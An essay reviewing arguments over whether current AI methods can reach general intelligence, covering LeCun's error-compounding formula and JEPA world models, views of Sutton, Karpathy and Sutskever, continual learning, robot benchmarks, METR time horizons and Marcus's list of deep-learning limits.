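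He did worse on a prediction that a taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points would come no earlier than 2032. By January 2025 he admitted that Waymo's service in San Francisco looked and felt like such a service. He did not count his prediction as wrong, because remote workers help the cars and the cars do not always stop where he wants. Yet in 2026 he agreed to count cars with remote help towards the fifty cities. Under that rule, and leaving aside his complaint about where the cars stop, the earlier prediction would be wrong by at least seven years. He also warned in January 2024 that another AI winter might come soon, which proved far too gloomy.

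Yann LeCun has a more demanding standard. In 2026 he was still pointing out that no company has a car that can drive anywhere, or one that learns to drive in hours as a teenager does. A teenager who practises for 20 hours at 25 miles an hour covers 500 miles, while Google's test cars had covered about 2,600 times that distance by 2015 and were not ready. The comparison leaves out the sixteen or so years the teenager has already spent learning how objects and people move, and newly qualified teenagers are not especially safe drivers. But LeCun's standard takes into account how much experience and preparation a car needs before it can drive safely somewhere new, which Waymo's crash statistics cannot measure.

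## Learning on the job and models of the physical world

LeCun's complaint that a car needs far more practice than a teenager to learn to drive is part of his broader case against current methods. He thinks language models learn from the wrong kind of data and that making them larger will not fix this. Other well-known researchers also think current methods lack something. They disagree about what, but most mention an understanding of the physical world, the ability to keep learning after training ends, or both.

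### What a four-year-old has seen

In the slides for a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, compared a language model's training data with what a child sees. The model had about 10 trillion tokens of text. At two bytes per token, that is 20 trillion bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. LeCun assumed that the optic nerves have 2 million fibres carrying 10 bytes a second each, which gives:

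16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 fibres × 10 bytes ≈ 1,150 trillion bytes

This is more than 50 times the data the model had. LeCun concluded that most human and animal knowledge has nothing to do with words, so a system that learns from text will miss it. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he was still making the comparison at a Paris conference in July 2026.

The arithmetic is right, but bytes are a poor measure of knowledge. Most of what the eye sends in one second repeats what it sent the second before, whereas people mostly write down things they think are worth saying. Children born blind still learn how objects behave. The leading models of 2026 learn from images as well as text, so the argument applies less directly to them than to the models of 2024.

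LeCun's second complaint was that language models cannot plan. He pointed out that a model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, however hard the question is. Reasoning models partly get around this by writing out more steps, which adds computation. Anthropic's researchers found in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku often chooses a rhyming word before it starts writing the line that ends with it, which is planning on a small scale. LeCun also listed mathematics and tool use among the weaknesses of language models, but they have since become much better at both.

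LeCun mainly uses "planning" to mean that a system imagines several possible actions, predicts what each would do to the world, and chooses the one whose predicted result is closest to its goal. This requires a world model, and he doubts that predicting text can produce a good one.

### Errors in long answers

LeCun's best-known argument is a formula. Suppose that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then:

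P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If e is 0.001 and n is 1,000, this is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%.

| Error rate per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

LeCun wrote that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". Another version of the slide, which the marketing news site PPC Land quotes, adds the condition that errors are independent. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists three assumptions behind the formula: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error.

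The third assumption matters most. Suppose a model goes wrong on 0.1% of steps, but then has a 5% chance of correcting the mistake at each later step. In the long run it will be on track 0.05/(0.05 + 0.001) of the time, or about 98%, whether the task has a thousand steps or a million. Miranda proposes testing whether models with a checker behave more like this than like LeCun's formula. Some mistakes can't be corrected, such as sending an email to the wrong person.

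Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, dispute the first assumption. They cite measurements suggesting that only 5 to 10% of tokens depend on distant parts of the text, and argue that serious errors are concentrated in these tokens. This concentration does not by itself make a perfect answer more likely. If 1,000 tokens contain one error on average and all the risk falls on 90 of them, the chance of a perfect answer is still about 37%. The argument works only if the number of important tokens grows more slowly than the text. If a text of 10,000 tokens also had just 90 of them, the chance would stay at 37% instead of falling to 0.005%. The researchers present this slower growth as a hypothesis and have not measured it.

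The kind of text probably matters too. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) argues mathematically that an error does less damage when each part of a text depends only on nearby parts. It gives code as an example and contrasts it with poetry, where one early slip can spoil everything. Code is a debatable example, since a wrong definition at the top of a program can break every line that uses it.

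Experiments show that the independence assumption is wrong, and one way it fails is that language models can do worse over many steps than it predicts. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number. In every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models did the first step almost perfectly, but even the best in this experiment, Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning, had less than a 50% chance of still being right after 15 turns.

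The error rate rose as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes they planted, the worse the models did at turn 100. A model trained to continue a text in the most likely way will apparently continue an error-filled text with more errors. Larger models lasted for more turns, but they were no less prone to this.

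Reasoning models did not have the problem. Sinha and colleagues also measured how many steps a model could carry out in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four, while R1, the reasoning model built on it, managed more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. LeCun was right that plain language models break down over long tasks, and if anything his formula underestimated how badly. But more training of the same kind of network fixed this, which is hard to call a major redesign.

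The same formula can also support optimism. The number of steps a model can complete half the time is roughly 0.69/e, where e is the error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles the number of steps. At an error rate of 1% a model can complete 69 steps half the time, and at 0.1% it can complete 693. Sinha and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by the research group METR that the length of software tasks models could complete half the time was doubling about every seven months.

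The 17-million-line Riemann proof is an extreme case. If no mistake could be corrected, even a 50% chance of getting every line right would require an error rate below one in 24 million lines. Claude did not need to be nearly that reliable, because Lean rejects faulty steps and the model can try again. This refutes the formula as a general limit on what language models can produce, but it is weaker evidence about long tasks where nobody can check the intermediate steps.

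### Predicting a description instead of a picture

LeCun's proposed replacement is the *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA. An encoder turns a piece of video into a list of numbers called a representation. A predictor then uses the representation of what has happened so far, sometimes together with an action, to predict the representation of what comes next, without having to produce the next picture.

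LeCun's reason is that the world is only partly predictable. In a video of a ball rolling past a tree on a windy day, the ball's path is easy to predict, but the movement of each leaf is not. If a pixel is equally likely to be black (0) or white (255), a system that must predict a single value minimizes its average squared error by choosing 127.5, a grey that never occurs. This is why early video predictors produced blurred pictures. A language model avoids the problem by giving a probability to every possible next token, which is feasible because there are only about 100,000 tokens. Even a black-and-white picture of 16 by 16 pixels has 2^256 possible versions, far too many to list. A JEPA can represent the ball and omit the leaves, so it doesn't have to predict how they move.

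The design allows the encoder to give every video the same representation, in which case the predictor is always right but has learned nothing. Researchers call this *collapse*. One way to prevent it is to add terms to the training objective that penalise representations for varying too little between inputs or for repeating the same information in several of their numbers.

To act, a system built this way encodes its current observation and a goal observation. It tries out sequences of actions in its world model, picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal, takes the first action and plans again. LeCun wants to stack several such models so that the system can plan at different levels of detail. For example, someone going from New York to Paris plans to get to the airport, which requires finding a taxi, which requires standing up. They don't plan the whole trip in muscle movements.

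### V-JEPA 2 and AMI Labs

The best-known test of the idea is V-JEPA 2, a model that LeCun's group at Meta released in June 2025. *World Models* (2026), a survey, reports that it learned from more than a million hours of internet video. It could identify everyday actions in short clips 77.3% of the time, on a benchmark where the movement matters more than the objects. Predicting what someone in a kitchen would do next was much harder, and the right action was among its five best guesses 39.7% of the time.

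Meta then trained V-JEPA 2 further on 62 hours of video of a robot arm, so that it learned what the arm's actions do. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports that the model could then control arms in new places and pick up objects it had not trained on. Meta said it succeeded 65 to 80% of the time at picking up an unfamiliar object and putting it somewhere else. Success with so little robot data is good evidence for LeCun's claim that watching video teaches something useful about acting. But people had to supply the intermediate goals as pictures, so the robot did not do the layered planning he describes. Meta also published a test in which models had to distinguish physically possible events from impossible ones, and found that current video models did little better than guessing.

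A million hours is about 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake. Yet V-JEPA 2 clearly understands the world less well than a small child does, so the volume of visual data can't be the main thing that language models lack. LeCun could answer that children also act on what they see, or that V-JEPA 2's design needs more work. Either answer would mean that his comparison of bytes leaves out something important.

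LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs to develop world models. The company has raised $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). It has published little that outsiders can compare with the best language models. Tech Times also describes May 2026 preprints from LeCun's circle. Some support the theory behind JEPA, while another finds that current models are still brittle. In October, LeCun and Randall Balestriero released a study claiming that a small model with good data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size (Cadot, *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*, 2026). That would be evidence against relying on size alone, but it wouldn't show that the small model can do the language model's work.

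Michael Rabbat, who leads AMI's work on world models, said in September that the company was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). AMI is about a year old, so its lack of a product means little so far.

Its rivals do not agree that predicting pictures is a mistake. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) introduces a world model that generates images and up to a minute of video, keeps the scene consistent in three dimensions, and improves with more computation. LeCun had written in his slides that generative architectures "do not work for images". He was talking about learning to understand the world, and an attractive video doesn't prove understanding. Still, his argument would lead one to expect less consistent scenes when the camera moves.

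JEPA also departs less from current methods than the arguments about it suggest. V-JEPA 2 is a large transformer network trained on a huge amount of data, and its developers found that training on more video improved it. LeCun has changed what the network predicts. If he succeeds, critics of current methods could call the result a new paradigm, while defenders could call it deep learning with a better training objective.

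### Sutton, Karpathy and Sutskever

Three other researchers explained what they think is missing in long interviews with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the autumn of 2025.

Richard Sutton made the most basic objection. He argued that a language model learns to predict what a person would say next, which he did not count as a model of what will happen in the world. In his view, the model has no goal beyond the text, so nothing that happens after it responds can show that its response was wrong. He wanted agents that act, observe the consequences, receive rewards and keep learning from both throughout their lives, with no separate training phase. He thought understanding how a squirrel learns would get researchers most of the way to human intelligence.

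Patel replied that reinforcement learning already gives language models goals, such as solving mathematics problems. Sutton thought mathematics was a special case, because a system can compute the consequences of a step without experiencing them. The mathematical results of 2026 therefore don't refute his view. But they came from adding rewards to a model that had first learned by imitation, and Sutton had doubted that imitation was a good place to start.

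Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving, disagreed with Sutton about this starting point. He argued that a zebra can run soon after birth, so evolution must have supplied much of the ability. He saw pretraining as a crude substitute for evolution. He still expected it to take about a decade before agents could work like a capable employee, because they could not remember what people told them, were clumsy with computers and lacked several other abilities. He also criticized reinforcement learning for using one reward at the end to adjust every step the model took.

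One of Karpathy's examples soon went out of date. In the interview, he said that coding agents had been little help in writing nanochat, a small chatbot he built from scratch. In January 2026 he wrote that within a few weeks he had gone from writing most of his code himself to having agents write about 80% of it. In March he let an agent adjust nanochat's training for two days, and reported that its changes made the training about 11% faster. The agents still had no lasting memory, which was his main complaint.

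Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI co-founder, now runs Safe Superintelligence. He divided recent history into an age of research up to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and a return to research with much bigger computers. His main evidence was that models do better on tests than in practical work. He described two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and wins every contest. The other practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well and has the better career. He thought models were like the first student because they generalise much worse than people do. He expected systems that learn as efficiently as people to arrive in five to 20 years.

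After many people took Sutskever to mean that scaling was finished, he wrote a few days later that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements, but that something important would still be missing. So he accepts most of what the maturation view predicts about the next few years but holds a structural view of the final goal. Karpathy is closer to the maturation view, with a long timeline. Only LeCun and Sutton argue that the field chose the wrong approach, and they recommend different alternatives. LeCun would mostly replace reinforcement learning with planning, while Sutton would rely on reinforcement learning from the start.

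### Why networks forget

*Continual learning* means learning from new experience after deployment and retaining what was learned. An employee who hears on Monday how a client likes its reports will still know on Friday. Conversations don't change a deployed language model's weights, so the model starts each new conversation without information from earlier ones unless other software stores it.

A model could learn on the job by updating its weights after every conversation, but this causes *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new training destroys what a network had already learned. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this in 1989. They taught a small network to add one to other numbers, then taught it to add two, and it quickly lost the first skill.

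A network with two weights shows how learning a new example can undo an old one. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights start at 1, so it correctly gives 2 for the input (1, 1). It is then trained to give 3 for the input (1, 0). Only w₁ affects that output, so training raises w₁ from 1 to 3. The new answer is right, but the output for (1, 1) is now 4. Weights of 3 and −1 would give both answers correctly, and training on the two examples together, rather than one after the other, can find them.

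Developers can prevent much of a model's forgetting by mixing old training examples with new ones, but this gets expensive when the old examples are most of the internet. They can also change only the weights that matter little for older skills, or put new knowledge in a small additional network. These methods help, but companies still mostly rely on substitutes.

One substitute is a long *context*, the text that a model can take into account at once. Many models now accept a million tokens. At the reading speed LeCun uses, that would take a person about six days to read full-time, so a context can hold the experience of a project better than that of a career. A second substitute is to let the model write notes and read them later. Notes can last indefinitely, but they contain only what the model selected, and a skill such as balancing a tray is hard to write down. A third is to train a new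 version every few months. This changes the weights, but usually for all customers at once, so a company cannot easily teach the shared model one client's preferences.

Such memory made a large difference in results from 2026. GPT-6 Astra did far better on the ARC-AGI-3 games once software preserved its earlier reasoning as well as its notes. 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes, in Chinese, a robot test called RoboColiseum in which Astra had to put blocks into a box in four different layouts. It succeeded in all four with a record of its previous actions and in two without it. In both failures it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same unsuccessful attempt to place it. Four layouts are a very small sample, but one would expect this behaviour from a system that cannot remember its last try.

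Both results can support either side. The models did much better without any change to their weights, which suggests that better software can make up for much of what is missing. But the learning lasted only as long as the software kept the record, and neither test ran for the weeks or months a new employee takes to become useful.

### Robots in factories and simulated kitchens

Robots are the most direct test of whether a system understands the physical world. In 2024, LeCun complained that any ten-year-old can learn to clear the table and fill the dishwasher in minutes, but no robot could. In November 2026, a test by Artificial Analysis happened to include a dishwasher.

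Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes ten household and factory tasks for a simulated humanoid. Each language model practised a task five times and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. The test measures a simple form of learning on the job, although the final score doesn't separate what a model learned during practice from what it could already do.

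GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra made no mistakes at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart, and these three tasks account for 30 of its 61 successes. Every model could walk the robot to its destination, but over 90 attempts by all the models put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack and no laundry in the washing machine.

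LeCun's example has held up for language models, at least in this simulation. They did best when the hard part was working out what to do, and worst when it was handling slippery or floppy objects. RoboColiseum found a similar pattern with slightly older models. Language models beat programs built for robots at following instructions and judging positions, but all four did worse than a specialised program at tasks such as opening doors and pouring. In one case, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it badly, then lifted it without trouble once the instructions mentioned the handles. It seems to have had the skill but lacked a piece of common sense that most children have.

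A model's performance also depends on how it is connected to the robot. Anthropic found that its models mostly failed when they had to move the joints themselves, but could complete real tasks when they supervised software already trained to control the robot. A good score may therefore be due in large part to that software.

A model cannot always apply what it knows in words when it controls a robot. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when the situations were described in text, but when they controlled a simulated robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a knife to a toddler in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so this rate does not measure how often models would fail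 in ordinary use. Still, the results illustrate well LeCun's point that fluent language can hide a weak grasp of the physical world.

Specialised robot models are more advanced in some respects. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's latest *vision-language-action model*, which takes in camera images and instructions and produces movements. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), describes a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, in which a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed, with a success rate of 96%. A second model kept track of the overall job.

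DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the 96% figure covered or how fast the robot worked. If the figure refers to single brackets, the robot would get 40 wrong in every thousand, which is probably too many for a factory to leave it unattended. The earlier Gemini Robotics 2 scored much lower on fiddly tasks. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists 36% for screwing in a light bulb, 40% for a task with a ziplock bag and 32% for one with a dustpan. DeepMind says version 2.5 raised success rates by 30 to 100% over an earlier baseline, depending on the task. If that baseline was version 2 and the gains are relative, the ziplock score would now be between 52 and 80%.

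Progress has been unusually fast in the second half of 2026. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best system could do at least 80% of the time rose from 17% in August 2025 to 25% in August 2026 and 43% in November 2026. Language models now hold the first two places in Playground's overall ranking, ahead of every system designed for robots. Most tasks on real robots remain unsolved, and the robots are slow.

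This is awkward for LeCun, who had argued that language models lack the right kind of knowledge for physical work. He can fairly answer that these models also learned from images, and that they still cannot load a dishwasher. But the trend resembles earlier cases in which a weakness looked fundamental until somebody trained a system to overcome it. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the creator of a set of difficult household tasks for robots said he had "wildly underestimated" what cameras and simple grippers could do. He had expected spreading peanut butter and inserting a key to require a sense of touch. The developers instead trained a model on hundreds of recorded demonstrations by a person controlling the robot.

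This success doesn't resolve the complaint, shared by LeCun, Sutton and Sutskever, that current systems need too much experience to learn something new. A ten-year-old doesn't need hundreds of demonstrations to learn to load a dishwasher. Forecasts about household robots also have a poor record. Bhamidipaty and colleagues quote an analyst who told Time magazine in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away.

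## How each side argues from past progress

Forecasts of household robots have been wrong for more than forty years, and confident claims about what neural networks would never do have often been wrong too. Defenders of current methods cite supposed limits that were later overcome, and critics cite promises that failed. Both sides infer the next case from earlier ones, so their conclusions depend heavily on which cases they count.

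### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019) argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods keep beating hand-built knowledge because the price of computation keeps falling. Researchers usually work as if their computing power will stay the same, so building in human knowledge looks like the quickest way to improve a program. But if the price of computation halves every two years, the same budget buys 32 times as much after a decade. A method that can use all the added computation will then overtake one that can't.

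Sutton recalls that most chess researchers had tried to exploit human understanding of the game, and that they were "not good losers" when deep search beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. He tells similar stories about Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He explains the pattern by the falling price of computation, which makes his essay more persuasive than a list of successes would be. But his argument doesn't imply that any particular method will eventually do everything people can, and Sutton himself doubts that language models will.

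### The length of tasks AI can complete

Optimists also cite a trend measured by the research group METR. METR gives the same software tasks to people and to AI models, and treats the time a task takes a skilled person as its difficulty. For each model it then fits a curve, which in simplified form is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half, so h is called the *50% time horizon*. A model with a 12-hour horizon and k equal to 1 completes 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks. The 12 hours describe the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works.

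METR (2026) reports that its original data showed the horizon of the best models doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours in late 2025. Thirteen months later, the horizon would be about 18 hours if it doubled every seven months, and about 48 hours if it doubled every four.

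*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes how one forecast failed. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year. By early March, METR had already estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra did not take that estimate literally, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks long enough to separate the best models, and it had measured how long humans take for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

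In June Claude Mythos 5 was tested on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and METR could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks for an update in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgement.

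METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

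Equal steps on METR's chart also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that tasks taking people from two to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the earlier progress was easier than it looked, but the best models had passed this easy stretch by 2026, which makes the later progress more impressive.

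The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary work. Mazeika and colleagues (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counted how often evaluators judged the result at least as good as a professional's. The best agent managed 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 still falls short on most projects, but anyone who concluded from the first result that agents could not do such work was out of date within about a year.

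### If current methods do stall

Critics can accept these trends and still expect them to end before AGI, with no further progress until someone finds a new paradigm. Scott Alexander replied in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026) that finding one might not take long.

Alexander relied on Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something which has lasted t years will probably last about t more. In its usual mathematical form, the chance of still waiting after another x years is t/(t + x). The transformer dates from 2017, so in 2026 the median wait for an equally important advance would be nine more years, and the chance of one within three years (t/3) would be 25%. For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the same calculation gives a 25% chance within about five years. He concluded that even people who think AGI needs such a breakthrough should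 see a 25% chance of one within three to five years.

This is the chance of any advance of that size, whether or not it supplies what is missing. Alexander's list of landmarks also has a 43-year gap between the multilayer perceptron in 1967 and deep learning in 2010. He expects shorter gaps now because AI has far more researchers and AI systems can increasingly help them.

His second argument is that new paradigms have usually let scaling continue after an older one stopped turning extra computation into better results. He expects that if language models stalled, laboratories would spend a few months trying ideas they already have, and progress would then resume. Reasoning models fit this description well, but the perceptron doesn't, because researchers knew by the early 1960s that they needed to train hidden layers, and a practical method did not become widely known until 1986.

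### Four fallacies and a habit of being right

Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, saw a different pattern, in which early breakthroughs lead to bold forecasts and heavy investment, and then to disappointment and an "AI winter". In 1984 the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned of a collapse in funding if expectations ran too high, and a winter began about five years later. Mitchell blamed the cycle on four mistaken assumptions:

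- Success at a narrow task is progress towards general intelligence. This is the first-step fallacy that Dreyfus described.
- Tasks that are easy for people are easy for machines, and tasks that are hard for people are hard for machines.
- A program has an ability because its developers named it after that ability. McDermott called such names "wishful mnemonics" and suggested labelling a program's main loop "G0034" instead of "UNDERSTAND". Mitchell extended the point to benchmarks with names like "reading comprehension".
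- Intelligence is all in the brain, so a machine does not need a body, and hardware as powerful as a brain needs only the right software.

Mitchell's warning that tasks easy for people can be hard for AI has held up very well, since models that prove famous theorems still can't load a dishwasher. Her doubts about intelligence without a body look weaker, because those models did the mathematics without one. She also expected the cycle of AI springs and winters to continue, but five years later there had not been another winter. Her opening example, the failure of self-driving cars to arrive by 2020, now looks more like a delay.

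Narayanan and Kapoor (2022), in *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?*, argued that past success can lead to bad forecasts. Researchers who work on neural networks heard for decades that their method could not do various things, and they often proved the sceptics wrong. So when somebody tells them that AI cannot accurately predict crime or job performance, they tend to assume that this sceptic is wrong too.

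Narayanan and Kapoor think predicting people's futures is a different kind of problem from recognising objects. A photograph of a cat contains the information needed to label it, but a person's file may not contain the information needed to predict what will happen to them. If that information is missing, more computation can't supply it. They also objected that Sutton took his examples from fields with clear right answers. They contrasted these with the work of a car finance team that struggled even to define what its model should predict.

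Their point about missing information is a good reason to expect some limits to last. But they also wrote that deep learning worked well in "a limited set of domains and tasks", and that set has since grown to include research mathematics and much of everyday programming. Sceptics can fall into the same habit when, after seeing several periods of hype end in disappointment, they dismiss the next claim without checking whether it is different.

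### The radiologists who were not replaced

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, told a conference that people should "stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though he allowed it might take ten. *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), by Gary Marcus, opens with this forecast, which critics still often cite.

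Hinton's 2016 forecast was wrong about jobs. Deena Mousa reported in Works in Progress in 2025 that American hospitals were offering a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology, and that radiologists' average pay had risen by 48% since 2015. Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

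Part of the explanation is that radiologists do more than read images. Mousa cites a study in which reading images took up 36% of their time. If software did all of that reading perfectly, the same staff could handle about 1.56 times as many patients (100/64), and growing demand for scans could absorb much of the increase. Hinton's failed forecast is therefore good evidence that skill at a task does not quickly eliminate a profession, but weak evidence about whether neural networks can learn to read scans, which was the technical part of his claim.

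### High scores and useful work

Benchmark scores can mislead in a similar way. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and struggled to identify the main findings. They did better at analysing a data centre, where two Claude models reached the level of a contractor.

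METR found a similar weakness in November. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America. METR had also concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable results but probably could not fully automate AI research.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam converted the estimates from a general index of model ability, which may explain some of the gap, but a gap that large is hard to explain by the conversion alone.

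These results support the critics' complaint that progress on checkable tasks overstates how useful AI is, but they don't show that the gap will last. Epoch's test is a single measurement, and the Remote Labor Index shows that scores on messier work can also rise quickly. The most useful follow-up would be to test later models on Epoch's tasks with the same grading.

### Marcus's ten limits

Lists of limits written before anyone knows the outcome are a fairer test than famous mistakes. In *Deep Learning*, Marcus (2018) described ten limits of deep learning at the time and wrote that the field "may well be approaching a wall".

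He traced many of them to one weakness, which he illustrated with an experiment from 1997. He trained small networks to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers as examples. The networks could copy some even numbers they had not seen, but they failed on all the odd ones. Given 15 (1111 in binary), a network output 14 (1110). Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so the unit for the last digit had never needed to switch on during training. Two rules fit the training data equally well, "copy every digit" and "copy all but the last digit and write 0". The networks learned the second rule, whereas people choose the first. Adding more units or layers did not help.

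The table compares his ten limits with evidence from 2026. Some of the verdicts are debatable.

| Limit in 2018 | Now | Evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs a great deal of data | Reduced | An agent scored 75.56% on unfamiliar games without training on them | Frieder |
| Transfers little to new situations | Reduced | A language model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts with a simulated humanoid robot | Artificial Analysis |
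| Cannot handle nested structure | Overcome | A better prompt raised a model's score on SCAN from 16.2% to 99.7% | Rezaee |
| Infers little that is not stated | Overcome | The best models get 96–98% of everyday questions right, and people got 91% | Kelly and colleagues |
| Is not transparent | Standing | In one study, 30–60% of written reasoning steps barely affected the answer | Quanta Magazine |
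| Makes poor use of prior knowledge | Overcome | Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis builds on a library of existing mathematics | Lean and Mathlib communities |
| Cannot tell causes from correlations | Reduced | Models experimented with games and wrote down the rules as programs | Zeng and colleagues |
| Assumes a stable world | Reduced | Driverless taxis cope with changing streets but stop for remote help about every 200 miles | Hubbard |
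| Is easily fooled | Standing | The record for resisting altered images on CIFAR-10 has been 75.3% since 2024 | Bunzel |
| Is hard to engineer with | Standing | The best system does only 43% of robot tasks at least 80% of the time | Playground |

SCAN is an especially relevant test of nested structure because Marcus cited the paper it comes from as evidence that deep learning handles such structure poorly. How much data deep learning needs depends on the stage. A trained model can learn a made-up word from one definition, which Marcus thought deep learning had no mechanism for, but developers still train it on trillions of words. Marcus could also object that the Riemann proof used prior knowledge through Lean, which he regards as symbolic AI.

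Marcus qualified nine of the ten limits with "thus far", so the three that no longer hold don't refute him. He also wanted to combine deep learning with symbolic methods, not abandon it. His deeper claim, that networks fail outside the range of their training data, is harder to assess. Today's models copy odd numbers easily, but their training data also contains plenty of them. Either the models have learned to generalise better, or their training data now covers so much that fewer tasks fall outside it. The Go programs that lose to strange strategies suggest that at least some of this weakness remains.

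He also proposed challenges for the field, with mixed results. One was a school science exam. In 2019, a program from the Allen Institute for AI scored above 90% on the multiple-choice questions of an eighth-grade exam. Another was a robot that can assemble tents or furniture from instructions without vast amounts of trial and error. No robot is known to do this reliably.

### From "a wall" to "an unraveling"

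Leading researchers mocked Marcus's 2022 article. Sam Altman wrote, "Give me the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic", and LeCun, not yet known as a critic of language models, joked that cars with AI driving assistance were not hitting walls either. Marcus recalled both remarks in Fortune (2025) and argued that events had begun to prove him right, citing signs from late 2024 that adding data and computation was bringing smaller gains. But those signs concerned only pure scaling, while the article's title was about deep learning as a whole. Reasoning models, which also use deep learning, were already improving by then.

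The evidence looked best for Marcus in 2025. In May, The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025) described his basic belief that generative AI was too flawed to be transformative. In August, Lichtenberg's *'It's almost tragic'* (2025) treated GPT-5's disappointing launch as support for what Marcus had said for years. Nine months later, another OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 80-year-old conjecture.

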